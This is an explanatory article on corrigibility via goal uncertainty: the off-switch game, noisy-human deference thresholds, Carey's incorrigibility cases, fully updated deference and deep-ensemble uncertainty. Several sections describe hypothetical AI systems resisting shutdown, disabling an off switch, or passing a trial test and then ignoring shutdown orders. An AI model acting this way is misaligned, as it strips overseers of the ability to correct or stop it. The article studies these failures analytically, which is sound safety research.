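# Can Neural Networks' Uncertainty Estimates Support Deference to Humans in Unfamiliar Situations?

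## Why a machine unsure of human goals would defer

Deference through uncertainty is a proposal from artificial intelligence (AI) safety research for keeping AI systems open to human correction. Designers would give a system the goal of doing what people want but leave it unsure what that is, so that it has a reason to propose an action and let a person allow or stop it. The proposal is one of several ways to make a system corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down. How well it works depends on how well the system judges what it doesn't know. Most AI systems today are neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting many internal weights. A network's estimate of its own ignorance may fail in just the situations its examples did not cover.

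Alan Turing suggested in a 1951 radio talk that people might keep intelligent machines subservient by cutting their power at strategic moments. Stephen Omohundro pointed out in 2008 that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to prevent this, since it cannot reach the goal once it is off. Corrigibility therefore has to be designed in. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) lists four remedies. Designers can arrange the machine's payoffs so that it is indifferent to shutdown, keep it from learning that shutdown is possible, or make it prefer shutdown, which at least limits the damage. They can also leave it uncertain about its goal while it assumes that humans know that goal, which is the only remedy of the four that gives it a positive reason to consult anybody.

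### The off-switch game

The standard model of that reason comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). Two players, a robot and a human, face a single action whose worth to the human is a number U. Zero stands for nothing happening, so U is positive if the action would leave her better off and negative if it would leave her worse off. The human knows U but cannot write it down for the robot, which has only a belief, meaning a probability distribution over the values U might take. The robot's payoff is the same as the human's.

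The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off. Or it can announce the action and wait, in which case the human either allows it or presses the off switch. The payoffs, which both players share, are these:

| Robot's move | Human allows the action | Human presses the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

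Write π(U) for the chance that the human allows an action worth U, and E for an average taken over the robot's belief. Waiting is then worth E[π(U)U]. A robot that does not wait can do no better than act when the average E[U] is positive and switch itself off when it is negative, which is worth max(E[U], 0). The incentive to wait is the difference:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

Suppose a software assistant is tidying a person's files and considers deleting an old folder. It puts a 90% chance on the folder being clutter, which would make deletion worth 10, and a 10% chance on the folder holding the only copy of something the person treasures, which would make deletion worth −50. Deleting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. If the assistant asks first and the person answers correctly, it avoids the bad deletion, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average. Δ is therefore 5,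 the average loss that asking prevents.

Theorem 1 of the paper generalises this. A rational human, in the game's sense, allows the action whenever U is zero or more and stops it otherwise. With such a human the incentive becomes

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · Pr(U < 0) }

The left-hand term is the gain the robot would forgo by switching itself off, and the right-hand term is the loss it would risk by acting. Waiting secures the gain and avoids the loss, so its advantage over the better of the two alternatives is the smaller term. Neither term can be negative, so waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative.

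The theorem holds however confident the robot is, but the incentive to defer shrinks as its confidence grows. If the assistant put the chance of a treasured folder at one in a thousand instead of one in ten, Δ would drop from 5 to 0.05, and the trivial inconvenience of asking would outweigh it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues read the result as a case of a theorem in decision theory that free information never lowers the expected payoff of someone who can use it well. The human's choice carries information about the sign of U. If she lets the action go ahead, it was good for her, and if she presses the switch, it was bad, so the robot loses nothing by being stopped. This argument requires her choice to depend on the action's value. If something like lightning switched the robot off at random instead, waiting would be worth some fraction of E[U], which can never beat the better of acting and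 switching off.

The same point explains why uncertainty about goals had received little attention in AI. An agent that cannot learn more about its objective can replace its distribution over possible objectives with their average without changing its behavior. Uncertainty changes what the agent should do only when some observation could still resolve it, and in this game that observation is the human's decision.

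The model is deliberately simple, with one move and a human who never errs. It also makes the human the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that this assumption matters, because a robot with another source might do better to disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself. The game still applies more widely than the set-up suggests. Wängberg and colleagues stress that it describes any situation in which an agent can hand a decision to a person, and that the choice depends on the agent's confidence in its own judgement and in the person's. They also drop the bell-shaped beliefs that the original paper uses for part of its analysis. On the robot's side, only the probability that U is positive and the average size of the gains and of the losses matter.

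### What kind of uncertainty, and how good an estimate

A robot can be very unsure about U and still have no reason to ask. For example, it may not know whether an action is worth 10 or 1,000, but the human would allow the action either way. The rule of thumb that more uncertainty leads to more deference holds when the uncertainty is about which option the human would pick.

Statisticians usually distinguish instead between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, but more data of the same kind cannot reduce aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness or ambiguity in the data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by comparing a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Somebody who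 knows no Swahili may be as unsure about the word as about the toss, but they can look the word up in a dictionary, whereas watching earlier tosses won't tell them how the next one will land.

These labels do not always indicate when a machine should ask a human. Suppose that half of all users want old folders deleted, half do not, and nothing in the assistant's data distinguishes the two groups. The assistant's uncertainty is aleatoric, and another million pooled records would not reduce it. But asking the user would resolve it, because she knows what she wants. Asking does not help when the human knows no more than the machine, for instance about whether it will rain on a picnic that the assistant is planning.

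Bickford Smith and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) that machine-learning researchers have used each of the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several incompatible quantities. They propose starting from the decision at hand and its losses, and measuring the uncertainty in a belief by the expected loss of the best action available under that belief. This definition suits the off-switch game well because, if loss is negative utility, Δ is the amount by which the human's answer lowers the expected loss. The older terms remain useful, since most methods that engineers use on neural networks were built around them.

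Uncertainty estimates are well calibrated if the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days she gives a 70% chance of rain. Overconfidence means reporting less uncertainty than the actual error rate warrants, as when a program assigns 95% certainty to its label for each of a thousand images and mislabels a quarter of them. A single mistake does not prove overconfidence. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce two photographs that an image-recognition network called EfficientNet misclassified, one as a typewriter keyboard with 83% certainty and one as a stone wall with 88%. But even a perfectly calibrated network would get about one in six of its 83% predictions wrong, so showing that a network is overconfident takes a record over many cases.

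A network's calibration record covers only the situations where its calibration was measured. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system trained on and those it meets in use, as when a car that learned to drive on dry roads meets snow. Excellent calibration on dry roads does not guarantee that the network's confidence will be reliable on snow.

### From the game to a neural network

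The robot in the game is given its belief. A real system has to produce one, and deferring on the basis of it takes four steps. First, a network learns from human judgements to predict how much people would value an action. Second, another procedure estimates how far that prediction might be off. Third, a deferral rule uses the estimate to decide whether to ask or act, in the simplest case by asking whenever the estimate exceeds a fixed threshold. Fourth, a human has to receive the question in time, understand it and answer it.

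Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, build a small version of this chain. In their running example, a robot makes risotto for a human who likes a certain amount of butter. The robot cannot observe her taste directly, but learns about it from her comparisons, such as preferring 6.5 units to 3.5. It uses these to fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates her taste for each amount of butter, with a margin of error. The robot then compares a new recipe with the best one she already knows, and serves the new one, does nothing, or leaves the choice to her.

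In 1,000 simulated runs, each with 30 comparisons from a human who sometimes errs, a robot that kept only its best guess of the human's goals never deferred. Robots that also kept a margin of error did defer, and three ways of computing that margin led to similar decisions. The human's errors matter to this result because a robot certain of its guess has nothing to gain by asking and risks being wrongly overruled.

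Benavoli and colleagues call the robot without a margin of error a neural network, and conclude that designers should avoid models that provide no measure of uncertainty. The label is too broad, because their simulation used a best guess as a stand-in for an ordinary network, and engineers have several ways to attach an error estimate to a real one. The simulation does establish that the deferral rule cannot work without an error estimate, however good the predictions are. It gives less reason to expect that the estimate will be good, because the model assumes that the robot starts from the correct distribution over human tastes, which Benavoli and colleagues themselves call unlikely in real applications.

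The design is appealing because it tolerates a flawed network. A badly wrong prediction can do no harm if the uncertainty estimate flags it and the machine asks the human. But when the network is confident in a wrong prediction, the rule returns "act", the machine doesn't ask, and the human learns of the mistake from its consequences.

### Why unfamiliar situations matter most

Learned preferences are most likely to be wrong far from the cases that shaped them. In his doctoral dissertation, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) formalises this problem for objectives that people write by hand. He describes the world as a list of attributes that people care about and gives the robot an objective that includes only some of them. He proves that if the objective covers the attributes where a unit of resources does people the most good, and the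 robot does not waste what it takes from the others, then any progress on the objective also benefits the human, as long as the world stays close enough to its starting state. Farther away, this is no longer guaranteed, and under fairly general conditions a robot that keeps optimising a fixed, incomplete objective can cause unlimited losses.

He suggests that this may be why optimisation tends to work out well in the short term, since people's stated goals fit circumstances close to the present ones but stop matching what they want once the world has changed enough. His theorem assumes that the objective is right about everything it mentions. A network trained on human judgements may be wrong about some of those things too, so if anything the theorem makes such networks look more reliable than they are.

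The human's answer also tends to be worth more in an unfamiliar situation, since the system cannot easily get the same information elsewhere. Young (2026) illustrates this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* with a simple example. All the training data come from one kind of situation, where the outcome is a coin flip. In another kind, which never appears in training, a hidden fact determines the outcome and is equally likely to go either way. The system can learn nothing about that fact from any number of examples of the first kind, but it could learn it completely from one observation of the second.

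Young extends this to the case where the rare situation appears in only a small share of the training examples. The number of examples needed grows in inverse proportion to that share, so learning about a situation that occurs once in a million examples takes on the order of a million examples. The construction is extreme, because human preferences in familiar settings usually provide some evidence about preferences in unfamiliar ones. Young is not writing about deference, but a person who answers a question about the situation at hand supplies the kind of observation that the training data lack.

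Both considerations raise the true value of asking when a system leaves familiar ground. But the robot computes Δ from its own belief, and the proof of Theorem 1 does not require that belief to be accurate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an agent which overrates its own judgement will be hard to correct. If the estimated error grows as situations become stranger, the system asks more often where mistakes are most likely, as the proposal's designers hoped. If the estimate stays flat, the system acts as confidently in unfamiliar situations as in familiar ones, even though its guesses are worse. The proposal therefore depends on whether a neural network's estimate of its own error rises when it meets something new.

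## How much deference is lost when uncertainty is underestimated

The robot stops asking once the error in its belief is large enough, and how large depends on the human as well as the robot. Theorem 1 assumes that the human never makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analyse a human who sometimes does, and their second theorem gives the robot's incentive to wait for her answer as a function of its uncertainty.

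### Asking a human who makes mistakes

Their motivating example is an autonomous car that is driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because its task is clear and the toddler cannot judge how well it is doing it. Most people are better judges than that, but they do slip, mainly when little is at stake. The paper describes such a person as noisily rational and gives her this chance of allowing an action worth U:

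π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

The number β measures how error-prone she is. With β = 1 she allows an action worth 3 about 95% of the time, an action worth 1 about 73% of the time, and an action worth −1 about 27% of the time. As β shrinks towards zero she becomes the perfectly rational human of Theorem 1, and as it grows her choice approaches a coin toss.

The robot's belief about U is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The mean is its best guess, and σ is its estimate of how far off that guess might be. Theorem 2 then states that

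Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

In this formula, π′ is the slope of π, or how quickly her chance of allowing the action rises as the action gets better. E[π′] is the average slope over the robot's belief. C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess, either by stopping an action it expects to be good or by allowing one it expects to be bad.

The term |μ| Pr(C) is the loss the robot would expect from waiting if her decisions were unrelated to the action's value. The term σ² E[π′] is the expected gain from her decisions depending on that value. It is large when the robot is unsure and she reacts sharply to the difference between good and bad actions. If the average slope E[π′] is negative, so that she tends to stop good actions and allow bad ones, the robot always expects to lose by waiting.

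The proof uses the fact that E[U f(U)] = μ E[f(U)] + σ² E[f′(U)] for any smooth function f when U is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ². Waiting is worth E[U π(U)], which therefore equals μ E[π] + σ² E[π′]. When μ is positive, the best alternative is to act, which is worth μ. The value of waiting minus the value of acting is then σ² E[π′] − μ(1 − E[π]), where 1 − E[π] is the probability that she stops the action.

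The table gives the incentive to wait at four values of σ for an action with a mean value of 1. It compares a human with β = 1 to a perfectly rational human.

| Reported σ | σ² E[π′] | μ Pr(C) | Δ, noisy human | Δ, perfectly rational human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.048 | 0.279 | −0.231 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 0.178 | 0.303 | −0.125 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.562 | 0.352 | +0.210 | 0.396 |
| 3 | 0.991 | 0.387 | +0.604 | 0.763 |

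Suppose the correct standard deviation is 2, so the values of actions that look like this one to the robot vary that much around a mean of 1. A robot that reports 2 asks the human, but one that reports 1 acts without asking and gets an average value of 1, when asking would have given 1.21. It also expects about one in six of these actions to harm the human, when nearly one in three do.

For this kind of human and a normal belief, the break-even point has a simple exact form. The robot gains by asking whenever

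σ² > 2β|μ|

We can see why by taking a positive μ and writing the chance that she stops an action worth U as exp(−U/2β) / (exp(U/2β) + exp(−U/2β)). The denominator is the same for U and −U. Apart from a constant, the bell curve gives U a weight of exp(−U²/2σ²) × exp(μU/σ²), where the first factor is also the same for U and −U. The other two factors, exp(−U/2β) and exp(μU/σ²), cancel when σ² = 2βμ. Each gain that she mistakenly blocks then balances an equally large loss that she correctly blocks, so Δ is zero. A larger σ gives more weight to the losses.

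In the example the threshold is √2, or about 1.4, so a robot whose true uncertainty is 2 stops asking once it underestimates that by about 30%. If its true uncertainty were 3, it could underestimate it by about half and still ask. The design therefore tolerates some overconfidence, and more when the true uncertainty is far above the threshold.

### When an underestimate does no harm

The proposal works best when the human is perfectly rational. Every entry in the last column of the table is positive, as Theorem 1 guarantees, so the robot waits, the human decides correctly, and the result is the same as if the robot's uncertainty estimate had been accurate. In this case, underestimating uncertainty does no harm unless it leaves the robot completely certain.

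This protection is weak, however, because Δ shrinks much faster than σ. Cutting σ from 2 to 1 reduces the incentive from 0.396 to 0.083, and cutting it to 0.5 reduces the incentive to 0.004. If the time and attention needed for asking lower the payoff by 0.1, a robot that reports σ = 2 still asks, but one that reports σ = 1 does not. At a reported σ of 0.5, a reduction of 0.005 is enough to stop the robot from asking.

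Benavoli and colleagues prove, in their signalling-game version of the model, that a robot with no uncertainty never defers to a human who sometimes errs, as their simulation had also shown. If the human never errs, the robot is indifferent between deferring and taking the better of its other options, and any communication cost makes it prefer not to defer. Some uncertainty is therefore necessary for deference in both cases, though it is not sufficient when the human can err. The proof requires only that the robot be certain, so it also applies to a robot that is certain of something false.

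They conclude that a human who values her control should not penalise the robot for sending messages. This advice is sound for drawbacks she can choose to disregard, but not for others, such as the seconds a car loses while its passenger reads a question.

Neth (2025) points out in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that the favourable case also assumes the robot is certain it will revise its beliefs correctly, by Bayes' rule. The theorem that free information never hurts holds for such an agent. Exact Bayesian revision is computationally intractable in general, so a real system has to approximate it. An agent that assigns any probability to revising its beliefs wrongly will do better in some situations by refusing free information, but the argument gives no reason to think these situations are common.

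### Errors in the guess and errors about the human

A robot can be wrong about any of the three quantities in the inequality σ² > 2β|μ|. Halving its estimate of σ has the same effect on the decision as quadrupling its estimate of |μ| or of β, which measures how error-prone the human is.

An error in the mean can cause a larger loss than an error in σ. Suppose the correct belief has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 2, but the robot estimates the mean as 3. Its variance of 4 is below the threshold of 6, so it acts and loses 1 on average, whereas asking would have gained 0.21. The total shortfall is 1.21, compared with 0.21 for the robot with the right mean and the wrong σ. With the same mistaken mean and a σ of 3, the robot would have asked, because its variance of 9 exceeds 6. A σ that grows when the mean is likely to be wrong can therefore make up for the error.

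When an assistant is confident that an action is good, small faults in communication can also be enough to make deferring worse than acting. Neth discusses an example from Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the off-switch game, in which an assistant called Rob considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. If Rob believes the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely, booking outright is worth 10 on average and asking first is worth 18. If the range is instead −10 to 90, booking outright is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. Neth points out that Rob might mishear Alice's answer, and deferring to what he hears can then be worse than booking outright.

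Suppose Rob obeys whatever he hears, but mishears yes as no, or no as yes, with a fixed probability. Under the first belief, asking remains worthwhile until he mishears about 31% of answers. Under the second, it stops being worthwhile at just over 1.2%. The two beliefs span equally wide ranges, so the difference comes entirely from their means.

Training may distort the remaining quantity, β. Developers commonly train language models by having people pick the better of two answers. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) points out that the person choosing cannot compare some pairs, for instance because one answer is kinder and the other more accurate. If she has to choose anyway, she may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. The robot then infers from her inconsistent choices that she is error-prone,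 when she was only torn between two things she values. If it applies that conclusion to her use of the off switch, it will defer too little even with a perfect estimate of its own uncertainty.

A robot may also overrate how much it knows compared with the human. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives each player only part of the relevant information, so an AI may have reason to bypass even a perfectly rational human because it may have seen something she has not. A rational AI always defers to a human who knows more than it does and never defers to one who knows less. An AI that wrongly believes it knows more than a better-informed human will therefore bypass her.

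Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that avoiding these problems by making the robot overstate its uncertainty reduces the value it produces. In their model, a designer programs a robot to serve an unknown customer. The designer knows how preferences vary across the customer base, and the robot receives one noisy signal of what this customer wants. The researchers varied how uncertain the robot remained after the signal and measured the average value it produced, which peaked when the robot's uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian answer. Beyond that point, more uncertainty strengthened the incentive to wait but reduced the value, and did so more steeply when the robot had more actions to choose from. A very uncertain robot is also bad at picking which action to propose.

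The paper therefore warns about underconfident agents as well as overconfident ones, because an underconfident agent "will be ineffective". A designer who cares more about control than performance might still choose to overstate uncertainty. To make this work, the designer would have to inflate the estimate enough in the situations where it is worst, and may not know which those are.

### Uncertainty about the wrong things

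The examples so far assume that the robot's belief has the right general form and that only its numbers are wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines robots whose beliefs contain a more basic mistake. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of models that includes the off-switch game.

In Carey's basic game, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows the risky action's value. She recommends an action, and the robot decides whether to follow her recommendation. The robot has the right list of possible payoffs nine times out of ten. In the remaining cases, a programmer's sign error makes it believe that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

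The faulty robot is still uncertain, and it assigns the correct 50% probability to each case. But since 2 and 54 both exceed 1, it takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. In 5% of games she loses 50 as a result, which lowers her average payoff by 2.5. She can earn at most 2 in any game, so she loses on average whatever strategy she adopts. Adding an off switch that the robot may choose to obey does not help, because the robot has no more reason to obey the switch than to follow her recommendation.

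This robot's uncertainty is very large, with a standard deviation of 26, so a detector that looked only for low uncertainty would pass it as safe. But its uncertainty does not include the possibility that the risky action does harm, which is the possibility that matters.

Carey then tries several repairs. If the programmers hard-code the robot to shut down on command, the human can recommend the safe action and press the switch whenever the robot ignores her, which gives her an average of 0.9. This fails if the robot can reach its goal by a route that gives her no chance to press the switch, because the faulty robot will take it. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when it is working properly. Compensating it for exactly what it would lose by shutting down works if avoiding the switch leaves the robot slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding it leaves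 the robot slightly better off.

Another of Carey's cases defeats a safeguard against bad models that Milli, Hadfield-Menell and co-workers proposed in 2017. The robot obeys every order for a trial period and checks whether its model would have predicted them. If the model predicts badly, the robot defers from then on. Carey imagines a robot whose model puts a good action and a bad one in the same category. The human always orders the good action, but the robot registers only the category, so it finds its predictions perfect and passes the test. After the trial it performs the bad action every time. If the good action was shutting down, the robot then ignores shutdown orders permanently.

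Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should not depend on the robot's whole model of the world being correct. He recommends a small module that programmers could rigorously verify, and a design that gives the robot no incentive to remove it. His games show that such failures are possible, but he assumed the 10% error rate to illustrate them. The sign error is a crude mistake that testing might well catch. The lumped categories are harder to dismiss, because a network that learns its own categories from examples can fail to separate two situations if its training data never required it to.

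### Uncertainty that learning has removed

A robot also defers less as it learns. An assistant that has watched someone manage her files for ten years may know that she never keeps old installers, so it can delete one without asking. It is no longer uncertain because it now has the answer, and in the terms of the game nothing is lost by not asking.

Researchers disagree about whether this is reassuring. MIRI, the organisation of the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, raised the worry, known as the problem of fully updated deference, as an objection to the work of CHAI, Russell's research group at the University of California, Berkeley. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the dispute with an imaginary AI whose makers are pleased to have built something that pursues human preferences. The AI is unsure only about humanity's favourite colour,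 and announces that it will fill the universe with paperclips of that colour.

The objection is that an agent uncertain about what people want can defer to them, but it can also study them until it has learned all it can, and then it has no further reason to defer. If the possible goals it started with leave out the real one, it will end up confident in a goal that people do not share. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to avoid being switched off in the meantime, because it expects to serve its eventual goal better than people would.

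The one-move game hides that last step. Suppose an assistant has a hundred tasks ahead of it, proposes a bad first one, and receives an order to shut down. The order shows that the proposal was bad but gives little information about the other ninety-nine tasks, so the assistant may calculate that it would do more good by staying on and proposing something else. Giving the person a further option, "not that, but carry on", helps because an order to shut down then implies that nothing on the list is worth doing. But that inference is only as reliable as the person's judgement of a long list, and asking about each task separately means many more questions for the person to answer.

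Defenders of the uncertainty approach reply that the objection applies only when the agent starts with a faulty prior. If the prior gives some probability to what people really want and the agent gathers good evidence, its confidence will be justified, and people would be worse off if they stopped it. Critics answer that nobody knows how to write down such a prior, and that corrigibility was meant to protect people in case the designers got it wrong. Both sides accept that uncertainty alone doesn't protect anyone from a learner that has ruled out the truth from the beginning.

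A robot can be confident enough to act without asking for three reasons, which look the same from outside. It may have learned what the person wants. It may have reasoned correctly from a set of possibilities that omitted what she wants. Or its method for estimating uncertainty may be poor, so that it reports more confidence than its evidence supports. A better estimator would help in the third case but not the second. Designers can distinguish justified confidence from the other two cases only by checking how often the robot is right when it does not ask, including in situations unlike those it learned from.

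### The argument that deference fails where people need it most

The case against relying on a neural network's uncertainty for corrigibility combines a result about incentives with a claim about networks. It has four premises:

1. A system that defers because of its uncertainty asks only if the uncertainty it reports is large enough, given its best guess, the human's reliability and the cost of asking.
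2. In unfamiliar situations the system's guesses are worse, and a human's answer is worth more.
3. In those situations the uncertainty that a neural network reports does not rise enough to make it ask.
4. Nothing else in the system makes it ask.

If all four hold, the system acts without asking in the situations where people would most want it to check with them.

Premise 1 follows from the mathematics of the off-switch game, and holds by construction for a system that asks whenever its uncertainty exceeds a fixed threshold. Premise 2 describes a tendency with exceptions. Some unfamiliar situations don't change what the person wants, and in others she may be as unsure as the machine about what to do, which raises β and makes her answer less valuable.

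Premise 3 is an empirical claim, and evidence that networks are overconfident is not enough to establish it. With a mean of 1 and β = 1, a system whose true uncertainty rises from 2 to 6 in a strange situation, but whose reported uncertainty rises only from 2 to 3, is badly overconfident but still asks. Deference fails if the reported uncertainty stays flat or falls. It can also fail while the reported uncertainty rises, if the network's guess becomes more extreme at the same time. When the mean moves from 1 to 10, the standard deviation above which asking is the better choice rises from about 1.4 to about 4.5. Evidence for or against the premise therefore has to compare how fast the reported uncertainty and the predicted value change as situations become less familiar.

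Premise 4 is a matter of design. Engineers could, for example, require a system to ask before every irreversible action, whatever its confidence. Such a rule would not depend on the other premises, but it would give up the proposal's original appeal, which was that the machine would work out for itself when to ask.

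## Deep ensembles: reading uncertainty from disagreement

A neural network's simplest uncertainty estimate is its confidence. A classifier, a network that sorts inputs into classes, computes a raw score for each class. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The classifier's confidence is the largest of these probabilities. In a very common type of network, this confidence approaches 100% as an input moves far from the training data.

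### One network far from its training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. As long as the same units receive positive numbers, the network's scores are linear functions of its input. The network therefore divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat boundaries and applies one linear formula in each.

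Multiplying an input by a growing number α moves it outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line never returns to a region it has left. Since there are finitely many regions, it eventually stays in one. There, each class's score changes at a constant rate, and the class with the fastest-growing score leads by a margin that grows in proportion to α. With two classes and a margin of 2α, confidence is 88% at α = 1 and 99.8% at α = 3. The proof covers almost every direction and requires only that no two classes have the same slopes in a region, which should hold for any normally trained network.

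To see how soon this happens, the researchers scaled up random noise images until a network was 99.9% confident in some class. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on small photos of animals and vehicles, and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem does not strictly apply to images. But when the researchers moved the scaled noise back into the valid range, each of these networks was still more than 95% confident on at least 98% of the images.

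Ordinary images of an unfamiliar kind are a milder test. The animal-and-vehicle network's average confidence fell only from 95% on new photos of the kinds it had learned to 80% on house numbers, where every answer it could give was wrong.

Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, only delays the effect, because the margin still grows without limit. Training the networks to be unsure about noise worked better. The share of rescaled noise images classified with more than 95% confidence fell to 3.4% for the animal-and-vehicle network and to zero for the digit network, though it was still about half for house numbers. Even these networks reached 99.9% confidence when the images were scaled up enough. Hein and colleagues conclude that only a different architecture can solve the problem. They prove that if a network is built from bump-shaped functions centred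 on the training examples, its confidence approaches an even split between the classes as inputs move far from all of those examples.

### Training several networks and comparing them

Another approach keeps the architecture and trains several copies of it. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed this procedure:

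1. Choose a training objective that is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the best average score goes to whoever states the true probabilities. The usual objective for classifiers already qualifies.
2. Make five copies of the network and give each one different random starting weights.
3. Train each copy separately on the whole training set, shuffled into a different order.
4. Run all the copies on a new input and average their probabilities.

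An older way to make ensemble members differ is to train each one on a random resample of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that the random starts and the shuffling made the members differ enough without resampling, which hurt performance because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

The average of the members' probabilities contains two kinds of uncertainty, which entropy can separate. The entropy of a set of probabilities is −Σ p log p. With natural logarithms it is 0 for a certain answer and about 0.69 for an even choice between two. For any ensemble,

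entropy of the averaged probabilities = average entropy of the members + disagreement

The disagreement term is the average distance between each member's probabilities and the ensemble's, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero only if all members give the same probabilities. Suppose two networks each put 50% on yes. The total entropy is 0.69, and none of it is disagreement. If one network is certain of yes and the other is certain of no, the average is still 50% and the total is still 0.69, but all of it is disagreement. A single network's output of 50% does not distinguish these cases.

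Researchers usually treat the average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement as epistemic. This can be the wrong division for deciding when to defer. When users are evenly split over deleting old folders, as in the earlier case, well-trained members will all report 50%, so a system that asks only when its members disagree would never ask.

When networks predict a number instead of a class, each member of the ensemble can output a mean and a variance. The total variance is the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means, and the second term measures their disagreement.

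Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested the method by training networks on handwritten digits and showing them letters. The entropy of the ensemble's answers on letters rose as they added members, and a system could use high entropy as a signal to defer to a human. The members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. Adding members also improved accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, one network mislabelled 22.2% of images and an ensemble of ten mislabelled 18.7%. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls deep ensembles the de facto gold standard, but notes that their advantage narrows once the individual members are properly calibrated.

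### Which output to compare

How much an ensemble's members disagree depends on which of their outputs one compares. For example, five classifiers might each answer yes or no about a single number, x. Each multiplies x by its own slope (0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 or 1.5) to get a raw score, s, and converts s into a probability of yes with the formula 1 / (1 + exp(−s)).

| | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
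| Standard deviation of raw scores | 0.34 | 0.68 | 3.4 |
| Average probability of yes | 0.726 | 0.863 | 0.999 |
| Standard deviation of probabilities | 0.067 | 0.077 | 0.003 |
| Total entropy | 0.5873 | 0.4001 | 0.0107 |
| Average entropy of members | 0.5761 | 0.3755 | 0.0088 |
| Disagreement | 0.0112 | 0.0246 | 0.0019 |

As x grows from 1 to 10, the spread of the raw scores grows tenfold, while the spread of the probabilities shrinks to a twenty-fifth. At x = 10 the scores run from 5 to 15, but they all give probabilities of at least 99.3%. A system that defers when the probabilities differ will be most likely to defer around x = 2 and will never defer far from the data.

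Raw scores are not always the right thing to compare. All five classifiers predict yes for every positive x, and if the true slope lies anywhere in their range, that prediction is correct. Their agreement is misleading only if the pattern changes, for instance if the correct answer switches to no beyond x = 5. None of the five predicts such a change. The spread of their raw scores grows because the scores themselves grow, so it does not measure how likely such a change is.

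The same caution applies if the raw score is an estimate of U, the value of an action to the human. In the previous section's model, with β = 1, the robot asks when the variance of U exceeds twice its mean. Here the mean is x and the variance is 0.116x². At x = 10, the variance is 11.6 and the threshold is 20, so the robot acts. At x = 20, the variance is 46.4 and the threshold is 40, so it asks. It asks only because the bell curve assigns a small probability to harm, which none of the five members predicts. The members disagree only about how good the action is, and that doesn't give the robot a reason to ask.

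The usual procedure averages the networks' probabilities, which is more cautious than averaging their raw scores and then converting the result to a probability. At x = 10, averaging probabilities gives a 0.14% chance of "no", while averaging raw scores gives 0.005%, about thirty times less.

### How members come to share a mistake

Hein and colleagues' theorem applies to each member of an ensemble separately. Far from the data, every member's confidence in some class approaches 100%, so the ensemble's prediction is uncertain only if its members predict different classes. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes a standard ensemble as one whose members have the same architecture and training data and differ only in the random seed.

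Ensemble members trained on the same data all lack the same cases. They also tend to fill the gap in the same way, because networks generally learn simple patterns before complicated ones. Suppose that in the file assistant's records, every folder that people agreed to delete was both old and full of installers. Either feature would predict the training answers perfectly, but age is a single number and easier to learn than recognising installers, so all five members may learn to go by age. They will then agree, with high confidence, that a folder of old family photographs can be deleted. Nothing in the data contradicts their rule, so more random starts are unlikely to help.

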